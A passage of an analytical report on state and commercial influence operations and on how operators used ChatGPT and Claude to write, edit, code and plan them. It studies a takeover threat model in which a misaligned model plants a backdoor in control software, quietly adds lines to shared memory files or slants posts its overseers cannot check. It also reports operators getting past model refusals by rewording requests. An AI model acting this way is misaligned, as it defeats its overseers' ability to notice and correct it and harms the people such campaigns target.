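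The campaigns themselves look more ordinary. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, much as a Russian troll farm would have. Public opposition later forced Beijing to drop the policy. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed posts that played down opposition to the 2020 security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages for itself or others to use, as an analyst would, and people still had to decide what to do with the advice. Former American officials saw no sign that it ran an operation in the United States.

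The Record describes the personas as running on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, but most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek was widely used. The Times found DeepSeek mentioned on GoLaxy's website, as part of the company's public platform. GoLaxy may well have added a language model to its propaganda work since then, but the leaked documents are weak evidence of how well that works.

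GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiles and said it had no government affiliation. But it removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. Former American officials said spy agencies had information confirming its work for Chinese intelligence.

A month after the Vanderbilt team revealed the GoLaxy files, documents leaked from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. According to Benson and Goldstein, Geedge was combining people's internet traffic, locations and social contacts into single profiles, and it has exported systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. An AI building its own network could not scrape such records from the web, though the published accounts don't show that anyone has fed them to a persona-writing system. In 2024, Geedge's researchers were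 complaining that they lacked the chips for their plans, and they turned to simpler methods. That complaint is more believable than most of what GoLaxy wrote about itself, because it wasn't meant to impress customers.

### The Social Design Agency: from the Kremlin's themes to the comment section

Outsiders have obtained more internal files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger, than from any other firm in the business. The FBI obtained some of them, European reporters received a large leak in 2024, and 73 more files came out in 2026. Together they show the whole process, from the Kremlin approving a theme to a comment appearing under a news story.

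In a manual for a campaign in Ukraine, the agency divided its work into monitoring, analytics, content production and content delivery. For monitoring, it kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, about a fifth of them American, and another of over 1,900 "anti-influencers" whose posts went against Russian interests. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, the agency judged its success using dashboards that tracked trends in public opinion.

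Production followed a template. Each article ran from 2,000 to 5,000 characters, and after an editor checked it, staff added ten comments and three social media teasers. For one campaign against Germany, staff drew up a table of 43 ideas, each with a target audience and a format. At least 27 invoices show that the agency paid for translation.

Posting used up accounts quickly. One plan called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany, or about 2,000 a day. Platforms kept removing the accounts, so another plan asked for many "perishable" ones that the agency was prepared to lose. For the United States, the agency proposed 200 longer-lasting Twitter accounts, four in each state, with half dormant at first. Together they were to reach a million subscribers within a year, an average of 10,000 each if the active accounts had to do it alone.

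Most of the accounts in the agency's plans were neither old nor established, so an AI that took them over would soon have had to replace them.

Staff did most of the work, including writing, editing and translating the articles. Bots helped to post, and AI tools made some of the images and videos for advertisements attacking American politicians. As late as May 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers.

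The newer files show the agency trying to automate more of this. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) lists eight projects for 2026, some already partly under way. One was a "self-filling" AI knowledge base about Germany that supposedly held over 200,000 pages. Another, called AI News, would produce hundreds of videos for French social media. A third would monitor nearly 10,000 accounts of opinion leaders. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) adds that the agency wanted to use the monitoring to place 2,000 messages where they would have the most effect.

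The German plan also set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The agency can't retrain other companies' chatbots, so it presumably hoped, as the Pravda network apparently does, that they would pick up its pages from the web. A similar plan for Armenia called for a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian changes to its most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three such sites, but the hosting company suspended them in June 2026. The prime minister the sites opposed won the election decisively. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them up to date. An AI might be able to do that editing, at least well enough for a search engine.

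A 2025 report written for the Kremlin credited a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of them from nineteen paid "project contractors". The Social Design Agency may not have written the story or the report. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject attributes both to Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation, and thinks the leaked chat server served the Kremlin's whole network of propaganda contractors.

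Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, read such reports and asked her superiors for money and approvals. This is closer supervision than the model in the invented agency had. But Zakharova and Sergei Kiriyenko judged themes, projects and results, and nobody at that level could have read 2,000 comments a day.

### The same methods in the United States and Israel

Western governments use many of the same parts. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret campaign to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. The accounts posed as Filipinos, and many used a slogan that means "China is the virus". The military extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where fake accounts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines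 contained pork gelatin and so were forbidden. The campaign ended in mid-2021. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged it to Reuters.

The contractor General Dynamics IT worked on that campaign. A later Pentagon audit found that the company had done a sloppy job of hiding where the accounts came from, according to a person who knew of the audit. In 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

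The US military has also sought AI tools. In October 2024 The Intercept published a wish list in which the Joint Special Operations Command asked for software to create online personas that look human but match no real person, complete with photographs and video. In another document, which The Intercept published in August 2025, Special Operations Command asked for AI agents that could survey online debate abroad, analyse it and respond with messages that served the military's aims. Such agents would have much more freedom than Meliorator's scenarios give a model, though neither document shows that anyone delivered a working product.

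The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and the public during the war in Gaza. The ministry hired Stoic, the Israeli company named in OpenAI's 2024 report on influence operations. Stoic ran hundreds of fake accounts that posed as Americans and wrote many of their posts with ChatGPT. The ministry denied any involvement.

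### How far to believe the contractors

Contractors write many of these documents to win or keep a contract. A promotional video in the first Social Design Agency leak resembles a film trailer, according to Laine and Morozova (2024). It shows the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, taking off his sunglasses and sitting down at a computer, and in the captions the agency boasts of 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that all 42 websites in screenshots of the agency's content system had existed. The agency may run others, but these confirmed websites are better evidence than the figures in the video.

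The agency also used its own exposure as a selling point. In one document, it summarised 15 publications about Doppelganger by news outlets, governments and companies such as Meta, and concluded that the West was worried because the project worked. By that reasoning, even investigations that found very little count as proof of the agency's success.

Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, read the 2024 files and argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* that the agency was better at impressing its funders than at persuading foreigners. He also argued that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. Rid told Lawfare that this fear increases the real threat, because governments and contractors enter the business when they believe it is powerful.

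A longer Lund University study, *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), supports much of this. It examines more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concludes that others overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

An operation that oversells itself can still do harm. The 2026 files include a report on severed pig heads that a group of men left outside mosques and Islamic centres around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court convicted three of the men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The report presents the press coverage as a success, as earlier ones did, but people did find pig heads at those sites. James Pamment, whose study had played down Doppelganger's impact, called the newer operations "a pattern of reckless escalation".

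Meliorator provides the best evidence of what an AI could take over, because investigators examined the code and identified the accounts. The Social Design Agency's chats and invoices are nearly as good on how the work was organised, but its project proposals are weaker evidence. GoLaxy's description of its personas is weaker still, since nobody outside the company is known to have seen one in use. James Mulvenon, a specialist on Chinese information operations, told the Times that the open question is whether the Chinese can do what they claim.

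### One login, many accounts

All these operations need a way to manage many accounts or websites from one place, and anyone who gained access to that place could in principle use all of them.

| System | What came together in one place | How outsiders got to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Meliorator | A panel for running the accounts, and email servers on two domains for registering them | The FBI traced the operation and seized the domains |
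| AIMS | A program for running a claimed 30,000 profiles | Hanan demonstrated it to undercover reporters |
| Social Design Agency | A content system for 42 websites, and a chat server shared with Kremlin officials | Someone leaked files and screenshots |
| GoLaxy | Profiles and incoming data, according to the company | An employee apparently leaked documents |

The Social Design Agency has a poor security record. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova drew up questions for Gambashidze and for Nikolai Tupikin, who was responsible for information security. Zakharova asked how a foreign intelligence agency had "easily penetrated" the network and taken all of the company's classified information. An unknown user had also tried to get into other people's accounts on the chat server. The company tightened its security, and somebody began reporting to Zakharova on how often Gambashidze came to the office.

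The agency's files leaked again anyway, and RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* traces the new ones to the communications platform that Kremlin and agency staff shared. The screenshots show the chats as they would have appeared in Zakharova's account. The leaks are not limited to contractors. The Insider's *Morality and ethics should play no part* draws on hacked correspondence from officers of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

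These breaches make gaining access by breaking in more plausible, but they do not show that it would work. A leaker only has to read and copy records, whereas an intruder who wanted to use the apparatus would have to publish through it for weeks while its staff were at work. No outsider is known to have done this with any of the four systems. Meliorator's central control over its accounts also helped the FBI, which obtained the email addresses behind the accounts, traced them to the domains and eventually reached a phone number belonging to one of the RT employees. An AI that took over such a network could be traced in the same way.

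The agency's people may be more useful to an intruder than its accounts. The agency could call on writers, paid distributors and retired generals willing to give interviews, whom an AI could not easily copy. The staff in the leaked chats used aliases such as "Immanuel Kant" and "Peter Parker" and texted one another requests and reports. Someone who controlled a senior official's account could have sent instructions in that official's name. The deception might not have lasted long, because the staff knew who was behind the alias "Kristin Kiler" and called her Sofia.

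A model acting from inside the agency would have an easier time. The agency's projects for 2026 already include work for a model, such as filling the German knowledge base and producing videos. The client would judge that work mainly by views and press coverage.

Zakharova's questions after the 2024 leak show that the Kremlin was worried about who had taken notes, who had got into the network and whether anyone was working for a foreign service. She did not ask whether somebody had changed what the agency published.

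## What AI developers found operators doing with their models

Leaked files mostly record what contractors told their clients. AI developers can see what operators ask their models to do, because every request to ChatGPT or Claude goes to the developer's servers. These requests show how much of the work operators have already handed to a model.

### What a developer can see

A developer often can't tell what a user intends, even when it can read the instructions for a batch of posts, the code for a control panel and the memo telling a superior how well the work went. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a grey zone, because translating a text or building a website may be ordinary work or part of an operation.

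Once the operator publishes the material, the developer has to search the web for matching text, ask the platforms, or rely on the operator's own boasts to trace it. Even the developer's account can therefore be uncertain. In the list of trends in its September 2026 report, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but when describing the same case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

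The cases are also a selected sample, as in any takedown report, because Anthropic picked the ones it considered most notable and novel. Some of the operators it caught were careless, such as the Iranian propagandists who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, then repeatedly told it where they worked. Anthropic found others through tips, including a Russian operator in the Central African Republic reported by the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner and one in Kenya reported by OpenAI. More discreet operators might never appear in a report. Those who run open-weight models on their own machines are missing altogether, unless they mention doing so to ChatGPT.

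So the cases are good evidence that some operators use models in a certain way, and poor evidence of how many do.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes nine influence operations, none of which used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

| Operation | Who ran it | State client? | Main work given to Claude |
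|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Yes, Russia | Scripts, posts and staff management |
| Russian state media | Four staff members and contractors | Yes, Russia | Rewriting and translating news |
| "Soft war" planning | Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Yes, Iran | Campaign plans, manuals and messages |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, the UAE | Reports, testimony and profiles |
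| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul firm | None established | Software for targeting voters and running accounts |
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | None established | Writing and rewriting articles |
| Campaign aligned with the MEK | People linked to this exiled Iranian opposition group | No | Impersonation, profiling and posts |
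| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One supporter of the ousted Awami League | None found | Stories in fixed batches |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One marketer | None found | Posts in batches of 50 |

Four of the nine worked for states, but the difference between them and the other five may be small. The operator of the Malaysian platform, for example, asked for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account and pursued a contract with the national communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that the regulator agreed. If it had, a private firm's software would have become part of a state's operations without any change to the code.

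The table also includes two enemies, Iranian state institutions and the MEK, that were both using Claude. An unintended tendency in the model could have affected both, and they were very unlikely to compare their results. The case that looked most worrying, in which many agencies rely on one model, already exists on a small scale.

### Drafting posts and reports

The smallest job an operator can give a model is to write up ideas that someone has already worked out. The Kenyan marketer supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into exactly 50 posts at a time. Many of the posts praised the energy secretary for stopping an electricity price rise. The marketer used the same template to advertise shops.

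Most of what OpenAI found in 2026 was also drafting. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes propaganda about AI itself. People who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients posed as Americans opposed to new data centres. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed the centres for rising electricity bills. Another group asked for cartoons that attacked American tariffs and technology policy and showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, though OpenAI's models don't appear to have written those posts.

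OpenAI has an interest in this dispute because it needs data centres and the false claims were about its own product. The operators linked to real news stories about electricity prices, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and found no sign that the posts had shifted it. OpenAI could not establish which institution the second group belonged to, and it connected that group to the claims about ChatGPT through behaviour on X, such as accounts reposting one another. The evidence supports the conclusion that some Chinese operators tried out these themes, but it gives no reason to think that Americans who object to data centres got the idea from China.

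The case makes one step in the invented agency's story more believable, because outsiders who found a fake network promoting a view about AI would now have a precedent for blaming the state behind it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published in August 2026, describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia. Operators in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any clue that they were Russian. They also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one of them, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's models did not produce the website's articles.

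The institute published a heated, unsigned statement disputing Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers say the institute falsely listed them as affiliates. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

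No part of this operation depended on a language model. The operators copied real scholarship, although a model could have written large amounts of fake scholarship for them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October with one Russian and one Iranian case. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought this looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

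The Russian operators, who worked on Latin America, mainly wanted help with reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. When it did, they asked for things like fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

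Operators repeatedly used models to help with reports to their superiors. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish such reports, and so did the people campaigning against data centres. In the invented agency, the ministry saw only summaries that the model might have drafted, which now looks realistic. A superior who judges an operation by such reports relies on the model as well as on the operator. The Russians were already taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, so although an operator would probably notice if the model changed the facts, they might not mind if it made them sound better.

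The operators' front organisation, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They apparently ran it through an invented persona called Mia Clark and recruited local staff who did real research in good faith. According to Antoniuk, those employees produced much of what the centre published.

An AI with money and an email account could in principle play the role of Mia Clark. This makes it somewhat more believable that an AI could hire the apparatus, at least for ordinary research work. Getting the same employees to do something strange or risky would be harder, and the Russians seem to have handled the forgeries themselves.

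### Editing inside a newsroom

A model has more influence over stories when it edits other people's work than when it writes as instructed, but a human editor usually oversees its edits.

Four of the accounts Anthropic banned belonged to people who supplied content to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. A contractor used it to write in Latin American Spanish for another branch of Sputnik, where a presenter oversaw the work. An employee of a state outlet used it to write screen captions, voiceovers and headlines from newswires and official statements, some of which aired. Anthropic writes that in each case Claude was added to an existing, professionally edited process.

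At one point Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Claude's departure from what the operator wanted lasted only until the operator read the text. A slant that the operator didn't recognise would be harder to correct.

The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group set up in 2017. The station broadcast pro-Russian material daily as if it came from local journalists. Claude wrote scripts, job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label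 and carried on.

A model that advises on dismissals has some influence over who remains to check its work. The operator chose the criteria and made the final decision, so the model was far from being in control. But a station that uses a model to decide which journalists to dismiss probably doesn't have its journalists monitor the model.

LKM Company used Claude to write articles for roughly 70 websites that looked like news outlets. Its software requested each article in a fixed format, with a set length and links to other pages on the same site, so that it could publish the results automatically. Some articles were original, and others were real journalists' stories rewritten with a political slant, even when the original had nothing to do with politics. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of 127 per site, under the names of journalists who didn't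 exist. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts shared and commented on the articles.

Automation also helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The sites carried 318 articles about Congo in all, most favourable to its government. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict but found no evidence that a government gave the orders.

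Somebody at LKM or among its customers chose the countries and the political slant. Probably nobody read all 8,913 articles, in 20 languages, to check whether Claude had kept to that slant.

### Building the control software

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul firm, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for running more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, about as many as the FBI linked to Meliorator. The software gave new accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using them in the operation. One setting controlled how many artificial views each target would receive.

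The platform's constituency database drew on millions of voter records, and customers could use it to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. There was also a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which had the model rewrite genuine Malaysian reports several times and then published them under invented names. It did much the same with articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, after removing any mention of their source.

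The operators used Claude to prepare dossiers against an opposition politician and several civil-society groups, containing accusations that Anthropic says the operators made up. Claude looked for evidence to support allegations against named people and found none.

The firm advertised all this as "military-grade". Its dashboards listed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. Team Jorge and the Social Design Agency also claimed impressive numbers for their work.

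Writing the software gives a model less influence over any single message, but the influence may last longer. A misaligned model could leave itself a backdoor into the control panel or quietly change how the software picks its targets. Staff who need an AI to write their code may not be able to check it properly. Anthropic reports no cases of this. A backdoor would be useless to a model that could not reach the server later or that kept no record of it.

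Iranian institutions had Claude design how their influence operations were organised. It produced manuals, target databases, schedules for spreading messages and systems for managing personas. One set of documents laid out a nine-part programme of influence abroad, and another planned the funeral of the Supreme Leader. Claude also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, as part of a plan to cover 20. Anthropic reckons the planning would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

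These operations still involved many people. A "command room" in the city of Mashhad had a commander, and a content factory called Catapult used dozens of activists to repackage the security services' reports. The operators used the model to produce paperwork for an existing chain of command to approve.

### Running from saved instructions

The operation in Bangladesh needed very little supervision because it did the same thing every time. A program called fake_news_3.py repeatedly prompted Claude for a batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which amounts to 100 batches. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake," turned them into audio and video for rural viewers who had trouble reading. Another script scheduled uploads to YouTube well ahead of time.

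The model may have run unwatched for long stretches, but it had little opportunity to make use of that. It filled in the same form repeatedly, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it retained any memory of earlier batches, which it would have needed to carry a plan from one batch to the next. A tendency present in every batch could still have affected all the stories.

An operator linked to UAE officials ran Claude on a private platform as a persona called Deadshot. Across hundreds of sessions, a master file set out a doctrine and gave Claude the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. Working from this file and current news, Claude helped write intelligence briefs and reports for a front organisation that had copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It drafted speeches, which were not to mention the UAE, for two people to give at the UN Human Rights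 Council. It also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

To support the campaign, the operator paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. Internal reporting called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". One person chose the topics. According to the doctrine file, a few senior UAE officials were apparently due to receive the results. The file also carried the mission from one session to the next.

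The operation aligned with the MEK went further by using an AI agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without anyone directing each session. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political wing, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. They shared the agent, which was called Viktor and ran on Claude. Its memory files in each workspace held lists of approved sources and banned words, along with rules for managing accounts.

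Somebody used this agent to clone a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the style, and an instruction in Persian told it that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, and as far as Anthropic knows, they did not realise an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent made-up breaking news to more than 30 contacts at once.

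The operators went through 51,944 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted the people they found by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Appearing in such a database could endanger someone living in Iran, whether or not the propaganda worked.

The MEK's supporters had used a commercial model to build something close to the adaptive personas in GoLaxy's plans. With one stolen identity and a few dozen contacts, the operation was much smaller than what Simon, Altay and Mercier dismissed as speculative, but operators have now used the basic technique. Anthropic gives no evidence on whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

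An agent in the invented agency would have needed notes like these memory files to carry out a plan of its own. Anthropic describes people updating the MEK files. If the agent could also write to them, a line it added might influence later sessions, and colleagues who reused the file might never learn who had added it. One operator had stored the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for this kind of reuse.

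Central setups like these also let people produce content without coordinating or even knowing one another, which would make an odd change harder to trace. But a memory file is ordinary text, so anyone who opened it could read an extra line. Only experiments can show whether a model would add such a line unasked.

### China's police and the campaign ChatGPT refused to plan

In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which are covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in other provinces. The teams used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms, as well as Chinese ones.

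The reports also listed over 100 tactics. Operators flooded critical conversations with irrelevant posts and filed thousands of false complaints to try to get a critic's account restricted. They spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone. The user also described offline tactics, in which officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family and operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

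Most of these details are the user's own claims, and a police unit writing to its superiors has as much reason to exaggerate as a contractor does. But OpenAI found matching material for several of them. For example, the false news of Jie's death spread in August 2023, and Voice of America reported on it at the time.

In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help. The six-part plan included spreading negative comments about Takaichi, posing as foreign residents to complain about her stance on immigration, stirring up anger over living costs and American tariffs, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

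At the end of the month, the user returned and asked for help polishing a status report. The campaign had gone ahead with five of its six parts, leaving out the praise for Inner Mongolia.

The refusal changed so little because the operation hardly needed the help ChatGPT refused to give. The user had already worked out the plan and was asking for improvements. The unit had staff who could write posts, and it said it had approached Japanese influencers for support. It also had other AI models. OpenAI found the campaign's memes on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, and its own models did not appear to have made them. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. ChatGPT's refusal may have delayed the operation by two weeks, or possibly less.

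Platforms did it more damage. The user recorded that they had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

### Open-weight models and other refusals

According to the user's reports, the Chinese teams relied on AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly running open-weight models on their own computers. One monthly report described experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and knew about the local models only because the user had worked on the reports in ChatGPT.

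When a model runs on a police computer, its developer has no account to ban. The police can also retrain the model to refuse less, or keep an old version for years after the developer finds a fault in it. If that fault were a hidden aim, nobody outside the police could correct it.

If the police moved to an open-weight model, they would take over its oversight, since they hold the records of everything it writes and can read them at any time. Whether that is an improvement depends on what they look for, and the Kremlin's questions after the Social Design Agency leak suggest that security officials think first of spies.

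Local models have not replaced foreign ones. The two Chinese groups that attacked American AI used ChatGPT to do it. OpenAI called this ironic and could not explain it.

In other cases, refusals by ChatGPT and Claude had mixed results. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. Another user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". It gave 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it for surveillance.

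In the Malaysian case, Claude balked at one of the dossiers, which it recognised as political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted the security forces to act against real people. After Claude refused to name them as militants, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal gave those people some protection, because naming them would have put them in danger.

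An influence operation involves many requests to a model, most of which look harmless on their own, and a refusal blocks only one of them. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the same user had it edit reports on other campaigns like it.

When a model refused a request, operators noticed straight away, then argued, reworded the request or did the job some other way. The Malaysian and Central African operators kept using Claude afterwards. Operators may well put up with a model that sometimes refuses, as long as it is useful the rest of the time.

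### The decisions people kept

Operators delegated a good deal of writing, editing, programming and planning to the models, but in every one of these cases people set the aims, chose whom to target and which side to take, and controlled the money. Even in Bangladesh, where the software ran almost by itself, the operator had decided which party to support and whom to smear.

Some operators checked the results much more closely than others. The MEK's supporters had a committee to approve content and a chain of correctors below the managers. According to OpenAI, a Russian operator who wrote about African politics passed on detailed edits from a manager. If a model had added its own remarks to those articles, they would have had to get past an attentive reviewer.

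In other cases, it isn't clear that anybody read the text. One Telegram channel connected to the Burke Institute's promoters posed as an American outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Nobody fluent in English can have checked that line, whether a person or a model wrote it. A news site in Ghana published one of the Russian operator's articles after someone had deleted its dashes and left a sentence garbled. Operators who prompt in Chinese or Persian and publish in English may be able to judge only the general meaning of the text. They would find a slanted remark in good English much harder to spot than nonsense.

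Many operations use more than one model. The Russian operator writing about Africa asked ChatGPT for prompts to give Google's Gemini, which makes images. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian marketing operation that made videos with other companies' tools. The operator in Bangladesh probably also used another model, since Claude could not make pictures.

Using several models limits what any one of them could take over, but it provides less of a check than it might seem to. Staff can compare models only if the models do the same work, and the operators in these cases mostly use one model to write text and another to make pictures. Nothing suggests that they had a second model check the first one's writing.

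Access is now the least doubtful of the conditions the argument needs, because operators have already chosen to use AI models in state influence operations. If the model is commercial, though, that access lasts only until the developer notices. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts. A new account restores access to Claude, but an agent whose memory was stored in a banned account would lose its notes.

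Control is much less certain. These operations gave models room to slant a text, and some gave them a memory to build on, but none of the cases shows a model using either for an aim of its own. That is only mildly reassuring, because both companies were looking for users who broke their rules. Anthropic trains its detection systems to recognise people planning campaigns, choosing targets and writing campaign material. If a model had slipped an extra message into a fake citizen's post, investigators would have counted the post as evidence against the operator and had little reason to ask whether the message was the model's idea.

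## How long fake networks last and how many people they reach

An AI that gained control of a state's fake accounts could use them only until a platform removed them, and influence only the people who saw their posts. Platforms publish many figures on removals, but say much less about how old the accounts were or who read their posts.

### What platforms remove

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 fake accounts run from China. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that about 200 of them (0.1%) had tried to sway the American debate over AI and energy policy, but X did not say what the rest were doing.

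Networks of this size have existed since at least 2019. In August of that year Twitter (now X) identified 936 accounts behind a Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests and suspended a spam network of roughly 200,000 more. In 2020 it described another Chinese operation, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that amplified them. Either the operators rebuilt after each removal or Twitter had never found most of their accounts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government still had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before X tightened its sign-up rules.

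X removed large numbers of accounts two other times in 2026. In July it deleted 42,000 chatbot accounts. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) describes them as spam and does not connect them to any state. In October, shortly before the American midterm elections, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026).

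Operators return to YouTube after Google removes their channels. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 1,763 channels removed from one Chinese network in April and 5,090 from the same network in May. Google also removed 505 channels linked to a Russian consulting firm in April and 224 in May. It had removed 382 channels linked to a Russian consulting firm in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations*. Google doesn't name the firm, but if it is the same one, it kept operating for at least ten months despite the removals.

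Most fake accounts have nothing to do with governments. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. In the same six months it removed only one coordinated network that targeted a country in the European Economic Area. The networks it attributes to states can be tiny. In August 2026 Meta announced that it had removed a network run from Iran that had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, some of them posing as ordinary Americans. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the network had attracted thousands of followers.

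Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its main example is Doppelganger, whose operators still buy large numbers of advertisements aimed at France and Germany after years of removals. They began targeting Hungary before its election, and have started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States, each with its own methods.

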